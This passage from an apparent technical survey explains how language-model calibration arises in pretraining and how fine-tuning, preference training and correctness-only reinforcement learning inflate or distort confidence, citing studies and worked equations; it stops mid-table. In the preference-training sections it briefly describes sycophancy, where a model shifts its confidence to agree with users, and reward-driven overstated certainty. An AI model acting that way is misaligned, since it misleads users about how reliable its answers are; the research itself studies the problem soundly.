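When a question has lettered options, the whole answer is one token, so a model that is calibrated on tokens is also calibrated on answers. When a question is open, the same answer can be worded in many ways. A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so the probability of any one wording is a poor measure of how likely the model is to answer Paris.

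Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, add up the probability of all the wordings. A function $B$ sorts each possible response $z$ into a class by its meaning, and the probability of class $k$ is

$$\pi(k) = \sum_{z:\,B(z)=k} p(z).$$

The model's answer is the class with the highest probability, $k^*$, and its confidence is $c = \pi(k^*)$. In practice, one estimates $c$ by sampling many responses and taking the share that agree, so this is agreement-based internal confidence. Among questions with confidence $c$, $a$ is the share whose reference answer falls in $k^*$. The model is calibrated over meanings if $a = c$ for every value of $c$.

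Their main theorem says that this holds exactly when no adjustment from a certain family would lower the model's loss. Each adjustment multiplies the probability of every wording of the top answer by a factor $e^{\tau}$, where $\tau$ may depend on the confidence $c$ and on nothing else, and then rescales. For questions with confidence $c$, the average change in loss is

$$-\tau a + \ln\bigl(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}\bigr),$$

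which has slope $c - a$ at $\tau = 0$. This is the rescaling argument again, with a separate factor for each level of confidence and with the wordings of one answer in place of the set $A$. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time, multiplying all wordings of its top answer by 0.64 saves about 0.023 per question. The theorem is a full equivalence, and it holds for any way of sorting responses into classes, whether or not the classes have to do with meaning.

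A language model cannot apply the factor to whole responses, however, because it writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" answers less likely it has to start with the first token, and the new probability of each token $z_i$ works out as

$$\tilde p(z_i) \propto p(z_i)\,\bigl(1 - g_i + g_i\,e^{\tau}\bigr),$$

where $g_i$ is the probability that the response will end in the top answer once $z_i$ is in place. The adjustment is therefore easy only for a model that can tell, before it writes anything, how likely it is to end up at each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues make this their condition for calibration. The model need not know the correct answer. It needs to know its own distribution of answers, which a researcher can check without an answer key.

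The full argument is a conjecture, since only one step, the theorem, has been proved. It also assumes that pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused, and proofs exist only for weaker, similar claims. The argument predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. The mechanism should fail when a model reasons step by step, because a model usually cannot tell what answer it will reach before it works through a mathematics problem. Models trained on an objective other than cross-entropy may still be calibrated, but the argument gives no reason to expect it.

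### What the evaluations found

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two of the four datasets were mathematical, GSM8K (school word problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level problems). The others were TriviaQA and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that its makers chose to be hard for earlier OpenAI models. Each prompt contained five worked examples, and each model answered every question 50 times. A second language model grouped the free-form responses by meaning.

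| Model and style of answer | Did the theory predict calibration? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base, a word or phrase | Yes | Nearly all well calibrated |
| Base, a full sentence | Yes | Nearly all well calibrated |
| Base, step by step (mathematics only) | No | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned, direct | No | Many miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Instruction-tuned, step by step (mathematics only) | No | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

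Base models were as well calibrated when answering in full sentences as in single words, although sentences allow many more wordings. This supports the idea that calibration depends on the distribution over answers rather than the phrasing.

"Instruction-tuned" covers several kinds of post-training, so the table can't show which of them worsens calibration. A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B comes closer: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example responses, and a version that also went through direct preference optimization. The preference-trained version was clearly miscalibrated, while the other two, which were trained only with cross-entropy, were better calibrated. This comparison covers only one model family and one training recipe. The next section examines these stages in more detail.

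Base models are underconfident when they reason step by step. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 sampled answers was almost always correct, but its share of the samples, which measures the model's confidence, was often modest. The same models were calibrated on the same problems when they answered immediately, so mathematics itself does not explain the underconfidence.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested their condition directly. For Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes, they trained a small add-on to predict the model's eventual answer, right or wrong, from the question alone, without any reasoning. Across the five sizes and three answer styles on GSM8K, the models whose answers were easy to predict were also well calibrated. Answers were hard to predict and calibration was poor in the step-by-step cases and for the smallest model answering in sentences. These results fit the theory, but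 there are only 15 data points and most of the failures are in one answer style, so they don't rule out some other way in which reasoning upsets calibration.

A newer benchmark complicates the prediction about reasoning. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 models on seven datasets of science and mathematics questions. They too measured confidence by agreement among final answers, but only in instruction-tuned and reasoning models, and they found this confidence well calibrated even when responses ran to thousands of tokens.

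The results conflict less than they seem to. The theory gives a reason to expect calibration only where its condition holds, so calibrated reasoning doesn't refute it, but does show that agreement can be informative for some other reason. The measurements also differ. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the model judge each option separately as correct or incorrect. One of their main summaries is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which can be perfect even if the model is underconfident at every level. Still, the general rule that step-by-step reasoning ruins this kind of confidence no longer holds.

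Long free text shows a clearer limit to the calibration that pretraining produces. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared base models' uncertainty about their own continuations with their loss on human ones. The two would match in a calibrated model, but uncertainty per token rose as the models wrote, over passages of up to 1,024 tokens. In training, a model always continues human text, so small errors accumulate when it continues its own.

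The error shrank only slowly as models grew, roughly as model size to the power of −0.05 on encyclopedia articles and stories and about −0.3 on computer code. Cao and colleagues calculate that even at a power of −0.10, cutting the error to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data. They also cite a proof that a single adjustment to the probabilities of whole texts would remove the mismatch without raising the loss, but computing that adjustment requires a sum over all possible texts. Under the theory, pretraining should leave such an improvement unused because the model cannot easily carry it out.

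### Calibration without more knowledge

Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between calibration error and accuracy among base models that answered directly. Models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, though they were far less accurate than the largest ones. When a weak model can't answer a question, it can still be well calibrated by spreading its samples over many answers, so that its low confidence matches its low accuracy.

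Kadavath and colleagues had similarly found that models were not better calibrated on the tasks where they scored well in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. Their larger models were better calibrated, however, and other researchers have since confirmed this for multiple-choice questions. So size seems to help with lettered options but not with agreement over meanings. This may be because reading a list of options and matching a letter to an answer is a skill in itself, but neither group tested that.

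These findings fit the view that calibration comes from the training loss rather than from knowing more. However, the experiments only compared finished models, and none changed a model's loss while holding its knowledge fixed. The theory independently leads to the same conclusion, because its condition for calibration doesn't involve accuracy. So higher accuracy is no general reason to expect better calibration, and a later training stage with a different objective can raise accuracy while removing what kept the model calibrated.

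The guarantee also covers only questions that resemble the training text, with reference answers that resemble what the text would say. Base models failing on TruthfulQA would be consistent with Nakkiran and colleagues' account, because a model that predicts text well will often predict the popular mistake. Kadavath and colleagues got their good result on the same dataset by using lettered options, which put the correct answer next to the mistake in the prompt.

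### What cross-entropy does for discrimination

Calibration alone would leave room for Flat, which no relabelling can improve. Cross-entropy still prefers Split. Applied to whether an answer is correct, the logarithmic score divides much as the Brier score does:

$$\text{average penalty} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{information} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Uncertainty again depends only on accuracy. Information is the mutual information between confidence and correctness, the part of the uncertainty that confidence removes. At 60% accuracy the uncertainty is 0.67. Flat's confidence removes none of it, so Flat's loss is the full 0.67. Split's confidence removes all of it, so Split's loss is only its miscalibration, 0.13. A base model therefore lowers its loss whenever it becomes more confident where it is right and less confident where it is wrong.

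Training can improve calibration more easily than discrimination. A model can fix its calibration by adjusting its confidence based only on how confident it already is. Improving discrimination requires other information that helps separate the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong, such as how often a name appeared in its training text.

A second theorem indicates how far the loss pushes a network to use such information. In *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) consider networks that predict a yes-or-no outcome, and ask whether they are calibrated within every group of cases that a smaller network could pick out. Flat would fail this test if a small network could tell from the questions which six Flat gets right, because Flat is right on all of those and none of the other four. To pass, a network would have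 to give the two groups different confidence.

According to the theorem, the lowest-loss network of a given size passes, up to a small error, for all but a limited number of sizes. If a network fails on some group, attaching the smaller network that identifies the group would lower the loss by at least a fixed amount. The lowest achievable loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises with size, so a small addition can lower it by that much at only a limited number of sizes. If the smaller networks have 1,000 nodes and the tolerated error is about 0.1, the lowest-loss network can fail at no more than about 100,000 sizes.

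The result holds even if the network's estimates are far from the true probabilities. But it concerns what networks of each size can represent, and doesn't guarantee that the usual training algorithm finds the best one. It also doesn't help where no small network could separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones. If nothing in the question or in what the model has learned distinguishes them, the best available confidence is Flat's.

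### What cross-entropy does not train

Text prediction does not teach a model to state its own confidence. When a sentence in the training text reads "I'm 90% sure it was Tuesday", the loss rewards the model for predicting "90", a number that depended on what the writer knew. A model can learn to predict such numbers very well without connecting them to its own chance of being right.

Kadavath and colleagues came closest to testing what a base model can report about itself. They showed a model an answer it had produced, asked whether the answer was true or false, and took the probability it gave to "true". This is still a token probability, but the token is now a judgement of the answer. Without examples in the prompt, the probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. Adding twenty examples improved calibration more than it improved the separation of right answers from wrong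 ones. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped, though less for code and mathematics than for short answers. The examples showed the model how to use the two options, but it seems the model already had much of the information behind its judgements.

Kadavath and colleagues first tried asking the model, before it answered, how confident it was that it could answer, on a scale from 0% to 100%. In early experiments, putting examples in the prompt brought no major gains on new kinds of task. They then added a separate output to the model and trained that output and the rest of the network on how often 30 sampled answers to each question were correct.

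After training on TriviaQA alone, the 52-billion-parameter version had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage. It was also very poorly calibrated on LAMBADA, because its predictions were low for nearly every passage. Adding LAMBADA and two other tasks to the training raised the AUROC on LAMBADA to 0.85 and fixed the calibration.

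Müller and colleagues tested the confidence that models state in words, but only in models that had already been post-trained. The models repeatedly gave the same few high numbers, and in the instruction-tuned models these numbers were unrelated to accuracy. But repeatedly sampling the same models' final answers gave a calibrated measure of confidence.

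## What fine-tuning on examples and preferences does to confidence

Both fine-tuning on examples and preference training can inflate a model's confidence. Fine-tuning can do so because developers often train on a small set of examples several times. However, it uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, while preference training uses a different objective, so one might expect a base model to keep its calibration through fine-tuning and lose it in preference training. The Mistral siblings in the previous section fit this expectation.

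### Fitting the same examples repeatedly

Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to the right answer on a training example. The model already gets this example right, so its accuracy there can't improve. But training keeps raising the probability because this lowers the loss, from 0.105 at 90% to 0.010 at 99% and 0.001 at 99.9%.

A network produces a raw score, called a logit, for each option and converts the logits to probabilities. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that if a network gets every example in a set right, multiplying all its logits by a constant above 1 lowers the loss on that set, and a larger constant lowers it further. They also prove that if the network gets at least one example wrong, some finite constant gives the lowest loss.

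The extra confidence is justified on the training examples, since a model that gets them all right should be 100% confident. But if the model gets 73% of new examples right and is still nearly 100% confident, its expected calibration error (ECE) on them is about 0.27.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) brought the problem to wide attention. On a set of photographs in 100 classes, an old five-layer network had an ECE of 4.85%. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.53%. In one training run, the error on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on new images got worse, meaning the network's probabilities became less trustworthy. ECE also grew with the depth and width of the network, though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown the cause.

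Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, measured calibration separately on training images and new images. They trained a small network for 100 passes over the same 10,000 pictures of cars and trucks. Early in training, its ECE was below 0.05 on both sets, even though it got more than 20% of the new images wrong. Later it fitted the training images almost perfectly and gave most of its predictions a confidence of 0.9 or more. Its ECE then approached zero on the training images but rose almost to its error rate on new ones. Networks that saw fresh images throughout training stayed calibrated.

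In the networks tested, the difference in expected calibration error (ECE) between training and new images was no larger than the difference in error rate. This pattern was observed on small problems and has not been proved, but it would explain why a single pass over a vast amount of text is less likely to harm calibration than many passes over a small dataset. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) found a similar pattern when it trained a reconstruction model's confidence output to its lowest possible loss. The output was calibrated on training frames but overconfident on others.

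### Correcting confidence with one number

Guo and colleagues also popularized a simple repair, temperature rescaling. It raises each option's probability $p_k$ to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

$$\tilde p_k = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. With $T = 3.4$, a split of 95/5 becomes about 70/30. The best $T$ is the one that gives the lowest cross-entropy on questions with known answers that the model did not train on. For the 110-layer network, adjusting $T$ alone cut ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. On most datasets, this matched or beat corrections with far more adjustable parameters, which suggests that most of the miscalibration was uniform overconfidence.

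Rescaling never changes which option is most probable, so accuracy stays the same. If every question has two options, it also preserves the ranking of questions by confidence, so AUROC stays the same too. With more options, the ranking can change. For example, a model might assign probabilities of 50, 48, 1 and 1% to the options of one question, and 46, 18, 18 and 18% to those of another. It is more confident in its answer to the first, but at a temperature of 0.5, its confidence becomes 52% on the first and 69% on the second.

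The method also depends on the questions used to choose $T$. If the model gets all of them right, Mattei and Loureiro's result applies again, and the best temperature is zero, which makes the model completely confident in every answer.

Newer image classifiers did not continue the trend Guo and colleagues had found. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 models from 16 families and found that several of the newest families were both highly accurate and well calibrated. Neither size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained the differences between families. For one model, increasing the pretraining set from 1.3 million to 300 million images left ECE after rescaling at about 0.018. Minderer and colleagues suspect that network design matters most.

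*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that the most recent image models were underconfident on familiar kinds of image. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for an older model. Rescaling reduced their ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021, respectively. But on badly corrupted images, rescaling increased the ECE of another recent model, EVA, by up to 0.034. Corruption lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence, and rescaling had removed the underconfidence that partly offset this effect.

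More accurate networks are therefore not necessarily overconfident, and they need not all be miscalibrated in the same direction. A temperature chosen on one kind of data may also be wrong for another kind.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Language models usually learn most of their facts in pretraining, so fine-tuning examples may contain facts that are new to the model. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such examples in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked a base model, PaLM 2-S, each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and each time collected its most likely answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was right. Then they fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

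The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When accuracy on separate questions peaked, after five to ten passes, the model had fitted most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones, and the unknown ones had done almost no harm. The harm came with longer training:

| Fine-tuning examples | Test accuracy at the best stopping point | Test accuracy after 50 passes |
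|---|---|---|
| Only facts the base model reliably knew | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Only unknown facts | 37.5% | 25.8% |

The model trained on unknown facts also lost facts it had known. On questions the base model reliably answered correctly, the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

Gekhman and colleagues measured accuracy, not confidence, so their results don't show that training on unknown facts damages calibration or discrimination. It may do so, though, because fitting an unknown fact requires the model to give a high probability to an answer that nothing in its earlier training supported. If the model learns to do this in general, its confidence will depend less on whether its earlier training supported the answer.

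*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured discrimination and found that fine-tuning can improve or worsen it. It used the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the ratio for average token probability was 0.064 before fine-tuning, 0.364 after one pass and 0.345 at the end. For another of the seven confidence scores, the ratio fell over the same stages from 0.094 to −0.039 and then to −0.238. On school mathematics problems, the ratios for all seven stayed close to 0.

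### Training a model on its own answers

Fine-tuning a model on its own answers tests the effect of repeated fitting more cleanly, because the examples contain no outside information. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026), Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 questions, trained it for two passes on those answers, and repeated the cycle five times. They tested each version on 600 separate multiple-choice questions.

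The starting model was right 57.3% of the time with an average confidence of 96.3%, so almost anything that lowered its confidence would have looked like progress on ordinary ECE. Sumit and colleagues therefore calibrated the starting model with a temperature of about 10.5, applied the same temperature to the final model, and measured the difference between the final model's average confidence and its accuracy.

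| | Before | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| AUROC | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Accuracy on the most confident fifth of answers | 86.7% | 80.0% |

Accuracy and overall discrimination hardly changed, but average confidence ended 4.9 points above accuracy. The answers a user would trust most also became less reliable. This barely affects AUROC, which weights all pairs of answers equally.

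Self-training does not have to raise confidence. If $p_\theta(y)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to answer $y$, the average push from training on its own random answers is

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = 0,$$

because the probabilities always sum to 1. If a model answers "Paris" 70% of the time and "Lyon" 30%, then on average the examples that pull it towards "Paris" and those that pull it towards "Lyon" cancel out.

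Two common practices upset this balance. One is to leave out unlikely tokens when sampling. In this experiment, the model always chose the most likely token if its probability was at least 95%, so a 95/5 split in the model became 100/0 in its training data. The other is to train on each answer twice, which pulls the model towards the one answer it happened to give.

Sumit and colleagues tracked the entropy of the model's answers, which measures how spread out its probabilities are. The standard procedure kept 79.5% of the entropy in each round. Sampling without leaving anything out kept 85.6%, and training on each answer only once kept 94.4%. With both changes, entropy stayed flat, as the equation predicts, though they ran that combination only once. Despite the stable entropy, the model's calibration still drifted, and its confidence on the multiple-choice questions ended 7.3 points too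 low.

Changing the loss could improve discrimination. Training with focal loss, which gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts well, gave an AUROC of 0.742, compared with 0.704 for standard training, but left the model 13.2 points underconfident. Rescaling removed most of that error, and AUROC was still higher than with standard training (0.750 against 0.699). This gain may simply have come from fitting the answers less closely, since a version trained on half the data reached 0.721. The experiment is small, with one model and three runs for each main comparison, but it shows a model's calibration changing while its accuracy and AUROC hardly move.

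### What preference training aims for

Preference training in its standard form gives each response $y$ a reward $r(y)$ and charges the model for moving away from its starting version, called the reference model. If $\pi(y)$ is the model's probability of giving response $y$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the reference model's, the quantity to maximize is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

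The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. To find the best model, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting it above turns the objective into

$$\beta\ln Z - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

The last sum is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Under $\pi^*$, each response's probability is its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

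Suppose the reference model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30%, and the reward for the first is higher by 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies the odds of 70 to 30 by $e^{1/0.5} = 7.4$, which gives about 95/5. A reward gap of 1 is a mild preference. Under the usual loss for training reward models, described in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), it means that judges prefer the first answer about 73% of the time. A smaller $\beta$ sharpens the split more, while $\beta = 1$ would give only 86/14.

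If the first answer was right in 70% of such cases, the reference model was calibrated and the trained model is not. The objective does not penalize this loss of calibration, because the reward measures how much judges like an answer and the other term measures only the distance from the reference model. Real training stops short of the optimum, but it pushes the model in this direction.

### When rescaling can undo the change

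The next table starts with a reference model that is calibrated at 60%, 70% and 90% confidence on questions with two possible answers. It shows the model's confidence after training with a reward that always favours the answer the model already preferred. In the middle column, the reward gap is 1 on every question. In the last column, the gap is proportional to the reference model's log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and equals 1 on the questions at 70%.

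| Before training | Equal reward gaps | Gaps proportional to log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 92% | 80% |
| 70% | 95% | 95% |
| 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

With equally many questions at each level, ECE rises from 0 to 0.22 in the middle column and 0.18 in the last. AUROC is 0.67 in all three columns because the confidence levels stay in the same order. The last column is a uniform sharpening, and a temperature of 3.4 reverses it exactly. The same temperature only partly repairs the middle column, turning 92% into 67% and 99% into 78%. Subtracting 2 from each log-odds would repair it fully. A single temperature largely fixed the calibration of Kadavath and colleagues' preference-trained model, so the change in its confidence seems to have been close to a uniform sharpening.

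Rescaling fails when the reward gap varies for reasons unrelated to the answer's chance of being right. Suppose judges strongly favour an answer the model holds with 60% confidence, with a gap of 1.5, and only slightly favour one it holds with 90% confidence, with a gap of 0.25. Confidence rises to 97% in the first answer and 94% in the second, so the less reliable answer now ranks higher. A single temperature can't restore the order. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) identifies sycophancy as one likely source of such gaps: a model adjusts its confidence to agree with the user's beliefs, whether or not the user is right. Preference training can also help if judges check facts, because the reward then favours correct answers and training can add information that the reference model did not use.

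Rescaling also requires confidences that differ, so it cannot help Flat. In Sumit and colleagues' starting model, 283 of the 600 answers had a confidence of at least 0.999999, so rounding would have made many of those confidences equal. The researchers could still rank the answers because they had kept the exact logarithms.

Long responses raise a further difficulty because the optimum reweights whole responses, whereas developers normally apply a temperature one token at a time, which has a different effect. Mattei and Loureiro show that raising a language model's temperature token by token may not even increase uncertainty about the text as a whole.

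### Rewards for sounding sure

The same formula applies to how a model words its answer. Suppose that on doubtful questions the reference model writes "probably Tuesday" 70% of the time and "Tuesday" 30% of the time, and the plain version gets a reward 1 higher. With $\beta = 0.5$, the trained model writes the plain version 76% of the time, whether or not Tuesday is right.

Leng and colleagues tested whether reward models have such a preference, using numerical confidence scores instead of hedges. They took responses from a standard set of comparisons and made two copies of each, identical except that one ended with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, whether the original comparison had marked the response as better or worse. A model trained by direct preference optimization,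 which can serve as a reward model, showed the same bias.

Leng and colleagues compared language models before and after preference training. On a set of common-sense questions, the trained models gave more of their answers the highest confidence scores. The effect on calibration was less consistent. The researchers conclude that ordinary preference training worsened it, but for Llama3-8B, calibration improved in 9 of 12 comparisons, as measured by expected calibration error (ECE).

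Some of that improvement came from higher accuracy. When the model reasoned step by step on school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9% and ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was accuracy plus ECE, or 98.5% before training and 99.6% after. As in the 40-to-63 example, it answered more questions correctly but remained almost certain of its answers. AUROC barely changed, going from 0.514 to 0.523.

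A variant of the experiment exposed the bias more directly. Leng and colleagues added requests for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts and kept the ordinary reward model, so training could now reward high scores. When Llama3-8B answered without reasoning, the AUROC of its stated confidence fell on all six test sets:

| Test set | Before preference training | After, with confidence requests |
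|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.518 | 0.500 |
| Science questions | 0.607 | 0.505 |
| Common sense | 0.589 | 0.511 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.551 | 0.525 |
| Counting objects | 0.521 | 0.500 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.518 | 0.498 |

Accuracy plus ECE was at least 0.988 on every set, which suggests the model claimed near-certainty almost every time. Its stated confidence had not been very informative before, but now it was close to Flat's, and no rescaling could have fixed it. When Leng and colleagues retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence scores only on the better responses, the resulting language models were generally better calibrated. This supports the view that the bias in the reward caused much of the problem.

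### Before and after post-training

The best-known comparison of one model before and after post-training is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Post-training improved GPT-4's results on measures of factuality, but *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites the report as evidence that post-training damages calibration even when accuracy rises. GPT-4's probabilities could still be useful. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 on medical licensing questions were right 93% of the time, while answers with a similar probability from its predecessor, GPT-3.5, were right only 55% of the time. This comparison between two models doesn't isolate the effect of post-training.

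Later evidence is mixed. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared Qwen3 models with and without post-training and found that the post-trained models had lower ECE and higher AUROC at every size tested, using three methods of measuring confidence. Post-training recipes differ, so a result for one model family may not hold for another.

Terranova and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned models across five families, using multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Instruction tuning generally improved the discrimination of internal confidence but worsened its calibration, whether confidence was measured from token probabilities or from agreement among samples. Someone who measured only ECE would have concluded that instruction tuning reduced the models' knowledge of their own accuracy.

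By contrast, instruction tuning generally improved the calibration of stated confidence, both for percentages and for phrases such as "probably". Terranova and colleagues attribute this to the models getting better at following instructions and giving answers in the requested form. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from understanding the request rather than from better self-knowledge. Even so, stated percentages were the worst calibrated of the kinds of confidence they compared.

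## What a reward for correct answers alone leaves untrained

Suppose a model gives an answer that has probability $p$ of being correct and then states a confidence $c$. Under the correctness-only reward, the model earns on average

$$p \times 1 + (1-p)\times 0 = p.$$

The stated confidence $c$ does not appear. If $p$ is 0.6, the model earns 0.6 on average whether it states 60%, 95% or 5%.

Any single update does change the probability that the model writes a confidence such as "95%". In the most common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model answers each question several times and a program marks the answers. Each response gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average (most versions also divide by the standard deviation). Training then raises the probability of every token in a response when its advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage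 is negative. "95%" therefore becomes more likely if the model wrote it after a correct answer and less likely if it wrote it after an error.

These changes cancel on average. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* derives the average push on the logit of each confidence value a model might state:

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar u).$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the probability that the model states value $i$, $u_i$ is its average reward when it does, and $\bar u$ is the average over all values. The formula is meant for rewards that score confidence, but it also covers the correctness-only reward. The model states the number after giving its answer, so the number can't affect whether the answer is right. Every $u_i$ therefore equals $p$, and every push is zero. This applies only to confidence stated after the answer. A "maybe" in the middle of the reasoning can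 earn reward by leading the model to check a step.

Stated confidence can still change, because it depends on the same network weights as the rest of the model's behavior. A penalty for moving away from the starting model would limit this drift. At the optimum given in the previous section, training multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so after any given reasoning and answer the model would state each confidence value as often as before. But neither Damani and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues used such a penalty in the experiments described below. Calibration can also change while stated confidence stays the same, because training changes $p$.

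### How probability concentrates on fewer answers

Internal confidence is different because the reward acts directly on the probabilities of answers. Unless training also rewards variety, any distribution over correct responses is optimal, as Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*. If a question has two correct solutions, for example, a model that writes each of them half the time earns 1, and so does a model that always writes the first. Ma and colleagues wrongly state that, without a reward for variety, every optimum puts all of the model's probability on a single correct response. Their proof shows only that some optimum does, and they acknowledge the more general result in their appendix.

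The explanation for the collapse must therefore lie in how the model learns. The formula for the average push also applies to whole responses. A correct response with probability $\pi_i$ gets a push of $\pi_i(1-J)$, where $J$ is the model's total probability of being correct, so a response that is twice as likely gets twice the push. Suppose a model writes correct solution A 40% of the time, correct solution B 20% of the time, and a wrong solution the other 40%. A gets a push of 0.16 and B gets 0.08. If training follows these average pushes in small steps until the wrong solution is down to 1%, A ends at 88% and B at 11%. A was twice as likely as B and is now eight times as likely, although both earn the same reward.

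If A and B start out equal, the average updates keep them equal, but real training uses only a few samples per question, so chance breaks the tie. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, simulated this with a model that chooses among 300 responses, including two groups of 20 correct responses that start out equally likely. The two groups stayed equal with unlimited samples but drifted apart with 8, 16 or 32 samples per step, generally further when there were fewer samples.

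A solution that becomes rare seldom comes back, because the model can't be rewarded for what it doesn't write. With eight samples, a solution with a probability of 1% has about an 8% chance of appearing at all. In a second simulation, with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model, Li and colleagues ran 900 trials with equal and unequal groups. In 92.4% of the trials, one group fell below one expected sample per step within 1,000 steps. Only 2.6% of those groups recovered over the next 200 steps.

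Rewarding successes seems to narrow a model's output more than discouraging errors does. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the spread of the model's token probabilities collapsed most when training used only tokens with advantages of zero or more, and stayed wide when it used only tokens with advantages of zero or less.

### From narrow answers to confident errors

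This overconfidence arises on questions where the model remains uncertain, not on those it has learned to answer. A model that always answers a question correctly should be 100% confident in its answer, even if it has few ways of reaching it.

Suppose 100 questions look alike to a model, and the right answer is A for 60 of them and B for 40. If the model answers A with probability $q$, its average reward is

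$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,$$

which is highest at $q=1$. Here the optimum really does put everything on one answer, though not on one wording of it. Under the logarithmic score used in pretraining, the best $q$ would be 0.6. Moving from 0.6 to 1 raises accuracy from 52% to 60% without the model learning anything new about the questions. But ten samples now agree every time, so confidence measured by agreement is 100% for answers that are right 60% of the time.

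The same training also worsens discrimination. If another 100 questions split 90 to 10, the model should always give the more common answer to those too. Its agreement was 60% on one set and 90% on the other, which helped a user judge which answers were more reliable, but it is now 100% on both. Real training stops short of this optimum, but *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes the same tendency for training towards a single best answer to suppress plausible alternatives. In its example, a patient with fever and pain in the lower right abdomen may have appendicitis or a kidney stone. If a model names appendicitis in every sample, the doctor can't tell from the samples that a kidney stone is also plausible, and the doctor needs to know that.

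Narrowing also seems to spread from questions the model has solved to questions it hasn't. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that, during training, the model gave fewer distinct final answers to unsolved questions than the base model did. Ma and colleagues suggest this happens because a network's outputs change smoothly with its input, so a model that is nearly certain on a training problem will be nearly certain on close variants of it. But changing one number in a problem can make the old answer wrong.

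Ma and colleagues followed internal confidence through a training run of Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning mode switched off. Average confidence rose steadily from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Their averages over five mathematics benchmarks cover both kinds of confidence:

| | Internal, before | Internal, after | Stated, before | Stated, after |
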